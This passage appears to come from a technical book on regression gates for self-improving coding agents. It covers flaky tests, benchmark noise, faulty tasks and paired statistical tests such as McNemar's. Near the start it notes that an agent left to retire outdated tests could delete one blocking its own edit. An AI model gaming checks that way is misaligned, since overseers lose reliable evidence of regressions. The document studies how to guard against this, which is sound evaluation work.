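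A strict suite is well suited to edits that should make the code faster or tidier without changing its results. When an edit is supposed to change results, someone has to decide which tests are out of date. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the histories of real projects and retired a test only if a later patch by the developers had deliberately redefined the behaviour it checked. Letting the agent that proposed the edit decide is riskier, because it could delete a test that is blocking its edit.

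### Flaky tests

A *flaky test* sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) classifies the causes in 559 resolved reports from SAP HANA, a database system with millions of lines of code. The most common causes were badly coordinated parallel processes (23%) and tests that ran out of time (16%). Harness code can have both problems because it starts commands, waits for them and calls a model over a network.

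If a gate rejects every candidate with a new test failure, flaky tests can account for most of its rejections. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a Google finding that flakiness caused 84% of the switches from passing to failing in tests run after a change had entered the codebase.

#### Reruns

The usual remedy is to run a failed test again. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and does not block the change. In *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023) describe this rule and measure the harm that ignoring flaky tests altogether would do.

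Suppose a system reruns a failed test up to five times and blocks the change only if all six runs fail. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the test blocks the change with probability $p^6$. For a test that fails 10% of the time on sound code, this reduces false alarms from one in ten to one in a million. But reruns also hide real faults that appear only some of the time. If an edit introduces a timing bug that makes a test fail on 30% of runs, the reruns reduce the chance of catching it from 30% to 0.07%. Even a bug that makes the test fail on 90% of runs gets through almost half the time, because $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$.

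In 36 of the 559 SAP HANA reports (6%), a defect in the database itself caused the flakiness. One way to keep the benefit of reruns without missing such defects is to run the test equally often on the incumbent and the new version, then check whether it fails more often on the new one.

Too few reruns cause the opposite error, in which a flaky failure looks like a real one. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, studied 1,960 Java projects on GitHub's automated build and test service. After excluding reruns that only reflected an approval step, they found 52,610 builds that were rerun on unchanged code. In 35,634 of these (68%), at least one job both passed and failed. Of these flaky builds, 10,406 (29%) needed more than one rerun before the result changed, so they would have looked like lasting failures under a limit of one rerun. All the repeated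 builds used 31.6 years of computing time.

No practical number of reruns can prove that a test is stable. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) describes running tests 10,000 times and warns that even this could miss rare failures. A test that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000.

#### Quarantine

The other common remedy is *quarantine*, which removes a flaky test from the set that can block a change. This saves time but misses any real faults the test would have caught. Haben and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds from 2022 and found 2,343 tests that had revealed a fault by failing every rerun. Of these tests, 897 (38.3%) had been flaky in some other build. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with such a failure (73%), every test that revealed the fault had been flaky in an earlier build. If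 Chromium had quarantined each test after its first flaky result, no test would have blocked those 1,766 builds.

Predicting flakiness from the text of a test didn't solve the problem. Haben and colleagues trained a classifier that was right 99.2% of the time when it called a failure flaky, but it also called 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults flaky (76.2%). Its precision was still high because there were 217,503 flaky failures, so the mislabelled faults made up less than 1% of everything it called flaky. If such a classifier were chosen for its precision and used in a gate, the gate would miss most of the regressions its tests had caught.

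The number of failures doesn't reliably show whether the edit caused them either. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests in its data belonged to groups that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per group. A dozen new failures may therefore share one cause unrelated to the edit, such as a lost network connection.

Test suites that agents write may need more checking for flakiness. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports an automatic check of test code in open-source projects, in which the average rate of possible flakiness was 0.435 for agents' tests and 0.301 for people's. The agents were especially careless with random values and files. The check looked for warning signs in the code rather than observed failures, so the true gap could be smaller. Running each generated test several times on unchanged code before adding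 it to the suite would catch the worst cases.

### Agents that maintain code over many steps

A self-modifying system has to work on code it has already changed many times. The closest evidence comes from agents that maintain ordinary software. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 pairs of versions of real Python projects and had them develop the older version towards the newer one. The two versions were on average 71 commits and 233 days apart. In each round, one agent reads the tests the current code still fails and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them. There are up to 20 rounds, each starting from the code the last one left.

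The score for each round depends on how many tests the code passes. If the old version passes $n_0$ tests, the newer one $n_*$ and the current code $n$, then

$$a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n - n_0}{n_* - n_0} & \text{if } n \geq n_0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{n - n_0}{n_0} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the old version passes 80 of 100 tests and the new version passes all of them, code that passes 90 scores 10/20 = 0.5, and code that passes 60 scores −20/80 = −0.25. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds, $\sum_i \gamma^i a_i / \sum_i \gamma^i$, where $a_i$ is the score in round $i$ and $\gamma \geq 1$, so later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones. With $\gamma = 2$ and two rounds, an agent that scores 0.2 and then 0.6 gets 0.47, while the reverse order gives 0.33.

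This score is an average and can hide lost behaviour, so Chen and colleagues also report the *zero-regression rate*, the share of projects in which no change in any round broke a test that had passed. It was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models and above 0.5 for only two, both from Anthropic's Claude Opus series. In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 models, and each regression affected a smaller part of the suite for 11.

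The instructions forbade both agents from running tests, and each round built on the previous round's change, even if that change had broken something. The rates therefore measure how often agents break things without a gate, not how often such damage would get past one. The rates are probably better for current models, since newer models from the same company always had higher EvoScores.

### Inherited failures and unrecorded differences

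SWE-CI cannot show whether later rounds go badly because of the agent's earlier changes or because the remaining work is harder. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, separate the two with a method called CodeThread. They take a benchmark task and delete the bodies of the functions involved. An agent rewrites these functions, and its version is used only if it passes every test the human version passed and does not already solve the task. The agent then attempts the original task twice, once on the human code and once on its own.

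Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% of tasks solved, on SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger edits than SWE-bench Verified. Each agent made only one attempt per version, so chance accounts for some of the differences. In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, and 64% of those successes were on human code.

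The size and complexity of the rewritten functions did not predict which version would do better. The clearest sign in the code was a difference in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the human code might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's code continues with an empty one. Where the agent's version differed in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Such differences are much like the changed default in `shorten`. The suite still passes because no test checks for the difference, which then causes problems when someone builds on the code. These differences explain only some of the failures, since a language model that reviewed the failures linked 20.6% of them to such a difference.

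Pan and colleagues studied short sequences of real changes instead of rewritten functions. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with two models, attempted every second and third task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from their own earlier work. They solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). When the result also had to pass the tests from earlier tasks, the gap was 14.0 points. Nearly all of it came from starting code that already failed some of those tests:

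| Agent's starting code | Pairs of attempts | Fully successful from developers' code | Fully successful from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Part of the gap in the first row follows from the definition, because an agent that inherits a failure has to repair it to succeed fully. But agents that inherited a failure also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. Many of the inherited failures are unfinished work rather than regressions in the strict sense. At the second task, an inherited failure means that the agent's first change failed its own tests.

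One agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a string. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. When the next task called for similar behaviour elsewhere, the agent copied the faulty method and failed again. It solved that second task when it started from the developers' code. Agents could not see the tests in this experiment, so the 1.9% doesn't show how often they would repair a failure that a test suite had reported.

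The second row conflicts less than it seems to with CodeThread, where agent code passed every test and still made later work harder. Judged only on whether agents solved the new task, SWE-Maintain estimates a loss of 1.4 points for code that passes earlier tests, with a confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.1. CodeThread's average loss on bug fixes is 4.05 points, just outside that range, though it found larger losses on new features and on reorganising code. The tasks also differ. CodeThread's later task always concerns functions that the agent has just rewritten, while in SWE-Maintain the typical developer patch changes 17 lines in one file and about a quarter of the later tasks are unrelated to the earlier ones. Passing the test suite may therefore be enough protection for small, scattered edits but not for repeated work on the same functions, as when a system keeps rewriting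 its own main loop.

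## Benchmark baselines and the noise in them

Tests of the harness code cannot show how well the agent does its work, so a gate also needs benchmark scores. A *baseline* is the score of a reference version, usually the incumbent, under known conditions. Without one, a candidate's score of 72% could mean an improvement, a regression or no change.

### What has to stay equal

The difference between two scores measures the effect of an edit only if nothing else changed. Both versions need the same tasks, model, model settings, machine resources, time limits, and grader.

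Even the tasks can differ between scores reported for the same benchmark. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 70% of those 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, every model's score on a set of 198 science questions varied by host. Some hosts cut answers off early, and others refused requests when busy, which counted as wrong answers. Changing the harness can also shift a score, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A published score from another harness therefore can't serve as a baseline for a system that edits its own harness.

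Comparing two versions of a system requires giving them the same tasks, not just tasks with the same names. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a planned comparison in which one version would have worked on a transformed copy of each repository and the other on the original. The author rejected the design because the tasks would have differed.

### Stored scores and fresh ones

The baseline that takes the least compute is the incumbent's score from when the gate accepted it. Running the incumbent again beside the candidate gives stronger evidence, because chance may have raised or lowered the stored score and conditions may have changed since.

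*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also gives an example of an unlucky baseline. One configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three new runs of each configuration on the same five tasks, the overall lead was 0.0035 (95% confidence interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the lead on that one task was gone. In a self-modifying system, the incumbent's stored score is more likely to be too high, because a lucky score helps a version pass the gate.

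Conditions change because a company can update a model, or the servers it runs on, without changing the model's name. Repeating the candidate's runs today cannot correct for an update made since the baseline. The problem arises even over short periods, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka acknowledge in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). They had agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and measured the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. A larger model raised this chance by 0.0091, but its runs took place a day after the smaller model's. An earlier, smaller experiment with overlapping runs had found a similar gain of 0.0075, so a change at the host is an unlikely explanation, though the researchers could not exclude it.

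Alternating between incumbent and candidate exposes both to the same conditions but requires running the incumbent again for every decision. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) uses fewer runs. It runs each baseline three times to see how much the results vary, then judges most changes by comparing a single run against that variation. This assumes the changed system is about as noisy as the original, which the researchers checked by repeating nine of the 24 changed settings.

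A stored baseline can be good enough for an alarm. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes a system that compares a coding assistant's scheduled test runs with an earlier "anchor" run and alerts the maintainers when quality seems to have dropped. If the alarm is false, someone looks at the records unnecessarily. A gate that replaces the incumbent automatically needs a more reliable baseline, because nobody reviews the result first.

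### Five sources of noise

A measured score differs from the quality it is meant to estimate, even under equal conditions. Repeating the same tasks averages out errors that change from run to run, but not errors that every run shares.

| Source | Example | Do repeated runs remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The sample happens to contain many easy bugs | No, but more tasks reduce it |
| The agent's randomness | The agent searches a different folder on each attempt | Yes |
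| Machines and hosts | A slow server or a tight memory limit | Temporary slowdowns, yes; a fixed limit, no |
| Grader | A flaky test or a biased judge | Flakiness, yes; bias, no |
| Faulty tasks | The tests require a name the task never mentions | No |

### The variance of an average score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the first two sources with a standard result, the law of total variance. Suppose an agent attempts each of $n$ tasks $k$ times, and let $p_i$ be its chance of solving task $i$. If the tasks are a random sample of similar work and the attempts are independent, the variance of the average score $\bar{s}$ is

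$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{tasks}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{k}\right).$$

Here $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is the variance of $p_i$ across tasks, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between attempts at the same task. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

With pass-or-fail grading and an average success rate of $p$, the two parts always add up to $p(1-p)$. One run per task therefore gives a standard error that does not depend on the split. For 500 tasks at 70%, it is

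$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.0205,$$

or about 2 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores of this kind has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 2.9 points. A candidate would need a lead of about 5.7 points before a 95% confidence interval excluded zero. (Comparing the versions task by task can narrow the interval considerably.)

The split between $V_{\text{tasks}}$ and $V_{\text{runs}}$ matters once the agent attempts each task several times. Suppose it always solves 250 of the 500 tasks, never solves 50, and solves the other 200 half the time. The average is still 70%, with $V_{\text{tasks}} = 0.11$ and $V_{\text{runs}} = 0.10$. The table gives the standard error of this average in percentage points, first as an estimate for similar tasks in general and then for these 500 tasks alone, where only $V_{\text{runs}}$ contributes.

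| Runs per task | Similar tasks in general | These 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.48 | 0 |

Running 1,000 tasks once would give an error of 1.45 points, lower than any number of runs on the 500 tasks could achieve. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results, which would give an error of 0.65 points instead of 1.55. Related tasks are not fully independent either. Miller found that accounting for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Bugs from the same repository could be related in a similar way.

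Repeated runs are more useful for comparing similar versions, because mostly the same tasks are hard for both and the differences in difficulty largely cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The error from the models' randomness was about six times the error from the choice of tasks. An incumbent and a candidate with the same model and nearly the same code may well behave similarly, but an edit that affects only one kind of task could leave much more of the error from the choice of tasks.

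Wang also shows how to estimate the randomness from few runs, by computing the variance between attempts at each task and then averaging over tasks. This is better than the obvious method of computing the variance of the overall scores, because five scores give a very rough estimate. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the variance of the estimate from overall scores was about 500 times that of the per-task estimate. The per-task method assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on another, so it would miss an outage that makes many tasks fail together.

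### The same agent, ten times over

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) reports the largest measurement of an agent's own randomness. The study covered three open models, each with two harnesses and at two temperature settings. *Temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of each *token*, a word or part of a word. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, 60,000 attempts in total.

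The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs, which unlike this range doesn't tend to grow with the number of runs, went from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Five of the combinations show the pattern:

| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
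|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8%, 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2%, 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 21.4%, 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8%, 25.2% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8%, 65.0% |

These figures exclude the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. For Devstral-2 in the last row, the formula gives a standard error of 2.15 points when one run is used to estimate the score on similar tasks in general. Variation between runs accounts for only about a quarter of that variance.

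#### Why temperature 0 does not help

A model's output can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most probable token. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation for any combination, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with the nano-agent harness by 11 points.

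Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the system being measured and can make the remaining noise harder to remove. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variation between runs disappears, but $V_{\text{tasks}}$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

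#### How small differences grow

A model predicts each token from the ones before it, including those it wrote itself, so one different word changes the odds for everything that follows. In an agent, a different word can also lead to a different command, whose output gives the model different information.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in a task from Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. The first then generated a plan to search for a class, and the second a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

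Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the record. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. But runs that end in the same result also diverge early, so an early difference alone doesn't explain why an agent solves some tasks reliably and others only sometimes.

#### How many runs

The researchers recommend running each agent several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected improvement. They also suggest reporting the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts and the share it solves every time. For Devstral-2 in the table, these figures are 76.2% and 49.1% with five attempts, so it solved about 27% of tasks in some attempts but not others.

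At the median standard deviation, it takes about 9 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs to detect a 1-point improvement. For a gate that uses all 500 tasks, 9 runs of each version means 9,000 attempts for one decision, and the result covers only those 500 tasks.

The three models are weak by late-2026 standards, but stronger models' scores also vary. *EvoWeb* (2026), in which agents extend 32 web applications, reports a standard deviation in the overall grade of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that 23.1% to 50.8% of 65 tasks, depending on the agent, produced both zero and positive scores in three runs. A regression gate therefore needs a noise estimate from its own system, because a figure from another model or benchmark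 is not a safe substitute.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka show that a few runs can mislead. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on the flight task. The typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

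### Stable and unstable tasks

The agent's randomness affects some tasks much more than others. Podivilov and colleagues ran an agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 16 programming scenarios. Each scenario came in two versions, one with a relaxed simulated user and one with an impolite one, which makes 32 tasks. The agent passed the automatic checks on 15 tasks every time and failed one every time. The other 16 had mixed results:

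| Runs passed out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The researchers call the group of unstable tasks small, though it is half the benchmark. They chose GLM-5.1 because it was unreliable enough to show this variation, so a stronger agent would probably have fewer unstable tasks.

The overall quality index combines automatic checks with five scores from a language model that reviews each session. It averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94 between runs. The automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. A borderline task can pass these checks completely in one run and fail completely in another, while the reviewing model can give partial credit.

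If the 32 tasks were independent, these counts would give the pass rate a standard error of about 8 points from one run and 5.6 points from five. Nearly two thirds of the single-run variance comes from the agent's randomness. If the other 16 tasks are stable, running only the unstable ones five times gives the same improvement with 96 attempts instead of 160.

Relying on these stability labels for long is risky, because an agent can pass an unstable task five times in a row by luck. An edit can also make a stable task unstable, so the candidate needs some repeat runs on the stable tasks too. Leaving out the unstable tasks would make the score steadier, but a modest change in ability may show first on those tasks.

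### Machines

Agents install packages, compile programs and run tests, so their scores also depend on the computer they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's scores had not matched the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

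To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit:

| Change in setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limit to three times the recommendation | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| Three times the recommendation to no limit | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |
| Strict limit to no limit | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

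Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that level made new approaches possible. On a task to fit a statistical model, for example, some models first installed many data-science packages. This worked with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the task ended before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

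Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Raising the memory fivefold increased the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points until the setups are known to match.

Even when a gate tests both versions under the same resource limits, those limits affect which edits it accepts. For example, an edit that makes the agent run several tests in parallel could score worse than the old version under a tight memory limit and better under a loose one. Repeated runs at either setting would not reveal that the result depends on the limit. The limits should therefore match the machines on which the system will run.

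Repeating runs helps with temporary problems, provided the runs do not all happen while the problem lasts. Anthropic noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic to the model, though it did not measure the effect. It recommends spreading runs over several days and times of day.

### Graders

Saving an agent's finished work and grading it again can separate the grader's noise from the agent's. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this on 32 tasks in which agents try to make scientific programs faster. The score is the average share of running time saved, and a program that gives wrong results counts as zero. For GPT-6 Astra, grading the same programs again gave a standard deviation of 1.45 points, compared with 2.48 points between independent runs.

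Grading seems to account for about a third of the variance between runs, although three runs are too few to estimate the share precisely. Running times were fairly stable, but ten of 173 saved programs from two agents passed one grading and failed the other. Seven had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and three crashed in one of the two gradings. Grading again needs no model calls, so a gate can do it whenever the result is close.

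A language model used as a grader can also have a consistent bias. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 157 comparisons between agents built on those two models. The judges disagreed in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge picked the agent from its own model family, and in 5% each picked the other family's agent. Asking the same judge again would not remove this bias. It matters less when the incumbent and candidate use the same model, but it could decide the result if an edit switches the agent to a different model.

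### Faulty tasks

A benchmark task can also be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the audit, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

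An automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents with access to each task's code then investigated the flagged tasks several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so neither count includes any broken tasks among them.

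OpenAI found four main kinds of fault. Some tests check for details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail. Some instructions leave out a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer, and others point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the reviewing agents found it in only 4.1%.

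Broken tasks do not always lower the score. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of its tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score come from broken tasks.

Different benchmark faults affect a gate in different ways. Tasks that no version can pass shrink the measured size of any real change. If they made up 30% of a benchmark, a 5-point gain on the sound tasks would appear as 3.5 points. Tests that check too little can miss a regression altogether. Tests that require an unstated detail can reward the wrong edit, such as one that makes the agent guess the maintainers' usual class names. More runs would make such a gain look more certain but would not correct the fault in the tests.

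Repeated runs can still help find some of these tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually faulty. It recommends keeping, for each task, a reference solution that passes all the graders, which proves the task is solvable. A reference solution does not reveal tests that check too little, because it passes those too. Removing or repairing a task changes the benchmark, so the incumbent then needs a new baseline.

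## Testing a single change

If a gate compares two separate scores near 70%, each from 500 tasks, a candidate must lead by about 5.7 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Comparing the versions task by task reveals much smaller differences.

### Why both versions should run on the same tasks

In a *paired comparison*, the incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks, and the analysis uses the difference between their results on each one. A hard task tends to lower both results and an easy task to raise both, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shared difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the formula. If $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the two versions' results across $n$ tasks, the average difference $\bar{d}$ has the variance

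$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when both versions tend to succeed on the same tasks. Comparing the two scores separately leaves out this covariance and so overstates the uncertainty. For the candidate that raised the score from 60 to 63 out of 100, with 12 fixes and 9 breaks, the two variances are 0.240 and 0.233, and the covariance is 0.132. The standard error is 4.6 points with the covariance and 6.9 points without it.

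A *discordant pair* is a task that one version passes and the other fails. If $d$ is the share of discordant pairs and $\delta$ is the change in score, the variance of $\delta$ over $n$ tasks simplifies to $(d - \delta^2)/n$. If the versions disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so a lead of 2.8 points is enough instead of 5.7.

The agent's own randomness remains after pairing. Two identical copies of the earlier example agent, which solves 200 of its 500 tasks only half the time, will get different results on about 100 tasks. Pairing reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.0, and reducing it further requires more tasks or repeated attempts. With repeated attempts, the analysis should first average each version's results on each task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends comparing these averages with a paired t-test if their differences are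 roughly normally distributed.

### The exact McNemar test

For one pass-or-fail attempt per task, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant pairs. The candidate's true gain is the probability of a fix minus the probability of a break. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the two probabilities are equal, and each discordant pair is a fix with probability 1/2, like a fair coin toss. With $F$ fixes, $B$ breaks and $m = F + B$, the chance of getting at least $F$ fixes by luck is

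$$p = \sum_{k=F}^{m} \binom{m}{k} \frac{1}{2^m}.$$

This is the one-sided *p-value*. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the true chance is even lower. A gate at the 5% level accepts the candidate when $p$ is below 0.05.

Suppose a candidate has 5 fixes and 3 breaks. Of the 256 equally likely sequences of eight coin tosses, 56 have five heads, 28 have six, 8 have seven and 1 has eight, so $p = 93/256 \approx 0.36$. A greedy gate accepts any candidate with at least five fixes in eight discordant pairs, so its chance of accepting one that is no better than the incumbent is also 0.36. With 8 fixes and no breaks, $p = 1/256 \approx 0.004$.

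The same net gain can therefore be weak or strong evidence. For the two AgentDevel candidates with a net gain of 14, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the one with 42 fixes and 28 breaks, and about 0.002 for the one with 18 fixes and 4 breaks.

The exact test is stricter than its stated level because the number of fixes is a whole number. With seven discordant pairs, seven fixes give $p = 0.008$ and six give $p = 0.0625$. A gate at the 5% level would therefore accept the change only if all seven were fixes, and its real error rate would be 0.8%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports an average error rate of 2.0% for the two-sided exact test at the 5% level, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs.

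They recommend the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. A record of 6 to 1 then gets $p = 0.035$ and passes. The mid-p test doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate, but its error rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% probability, it needed 43 pairs on average, compared with 49 for the exact test. Giving up the guarantee seems worthwhile for a gate that would otherwise miss many small improvements.

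### How many tasks a test needs

The chance that a test detects a real gain of a given size is its *power*. A gate at the one-sided 5% level accepts a candidate whose measured gain is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gain $\delta$ must be about 0.842 standard errors higher still. Since the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, the number of tasks is

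$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{6.18\, d}{\delta^2}.$$

If 10% of pairs are discordant and the true gain is 2 points, the gate needs $6.18 \times 0.10 / 0.02^2$, or about 1,550 tasks. It would then see around 93 fixes and 62 breaks. Halving the gain requires four times as many tasks:

| True gain | 10% discordant pairs | 20% discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,200 tasks | 12,400 tasks |
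| 2 points | 1,550 tasks | 3,100 tasks |
| 4 points | 390 tasks | 770 tasks |

With 500 tasks and 10% discordant pairs, a gate has 80% power only for gains of 3.5 points or more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises deciding before the test what gain it should detect, and choosing the smallest gain that would change the decision. Attempting each task several times can help when tasks are scarce. In an example the book takes from Miller, sampling more answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

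A test with too few tasks also exaggerates the gains it accepts. On those 500 tasks, a candidate with a true gain of 1 point passes only if luck raises its measured gain to at least about 2.3 points, so the recorded improvement is more than twice the real one.

### SAGE

*SAGE*, published in September 2026, uses McNemar's test in a gate for a self-improving agent. It builds on *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a system that improves a *skill document*, the written instructions the agent reads before each task. SkillOpt's proposer studies finished tasks and edits the document, and its greedy gate scores each edit on a separate set of tasks. *SAGE* keeps the proposer and replaces the gate with one that has three conditions.

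The gate for accepting an edit first requires $F > wB$, where $F$ is the number of tasks the edit fixes, $B$ is the number it breaks, and each break cancels out $w \geq 1$ fixes. The gate also caps the share of previously solved tasks that the edit can break. If the incumbent solves 60 tasks and the cap is 5%, the edit can break at most three of them.

The third condition is an exact test that takes the weight into account. Fixes and breaks balance when there are $w$ fixes for every break, which means that fixes make up $w/(1+w)$ of the discordant pairs. The test therefore replaces the fair coin with one that lands on "fix" with that probability:

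$$p = \Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(m, \tfrac{w}{1+w}\right) \geq F\right].$$

With $w = 1$ this is McNemar's test. With $w = 2$ the coin lands on "fix" two thirds of the time, and the p-value for 18 fixes and 4 breaks rises from 0.002 to 0.10. A change with 8 fixes and no breaks still passes at the 5% level, with $p = (2/3)^8 \approx 0.039$.

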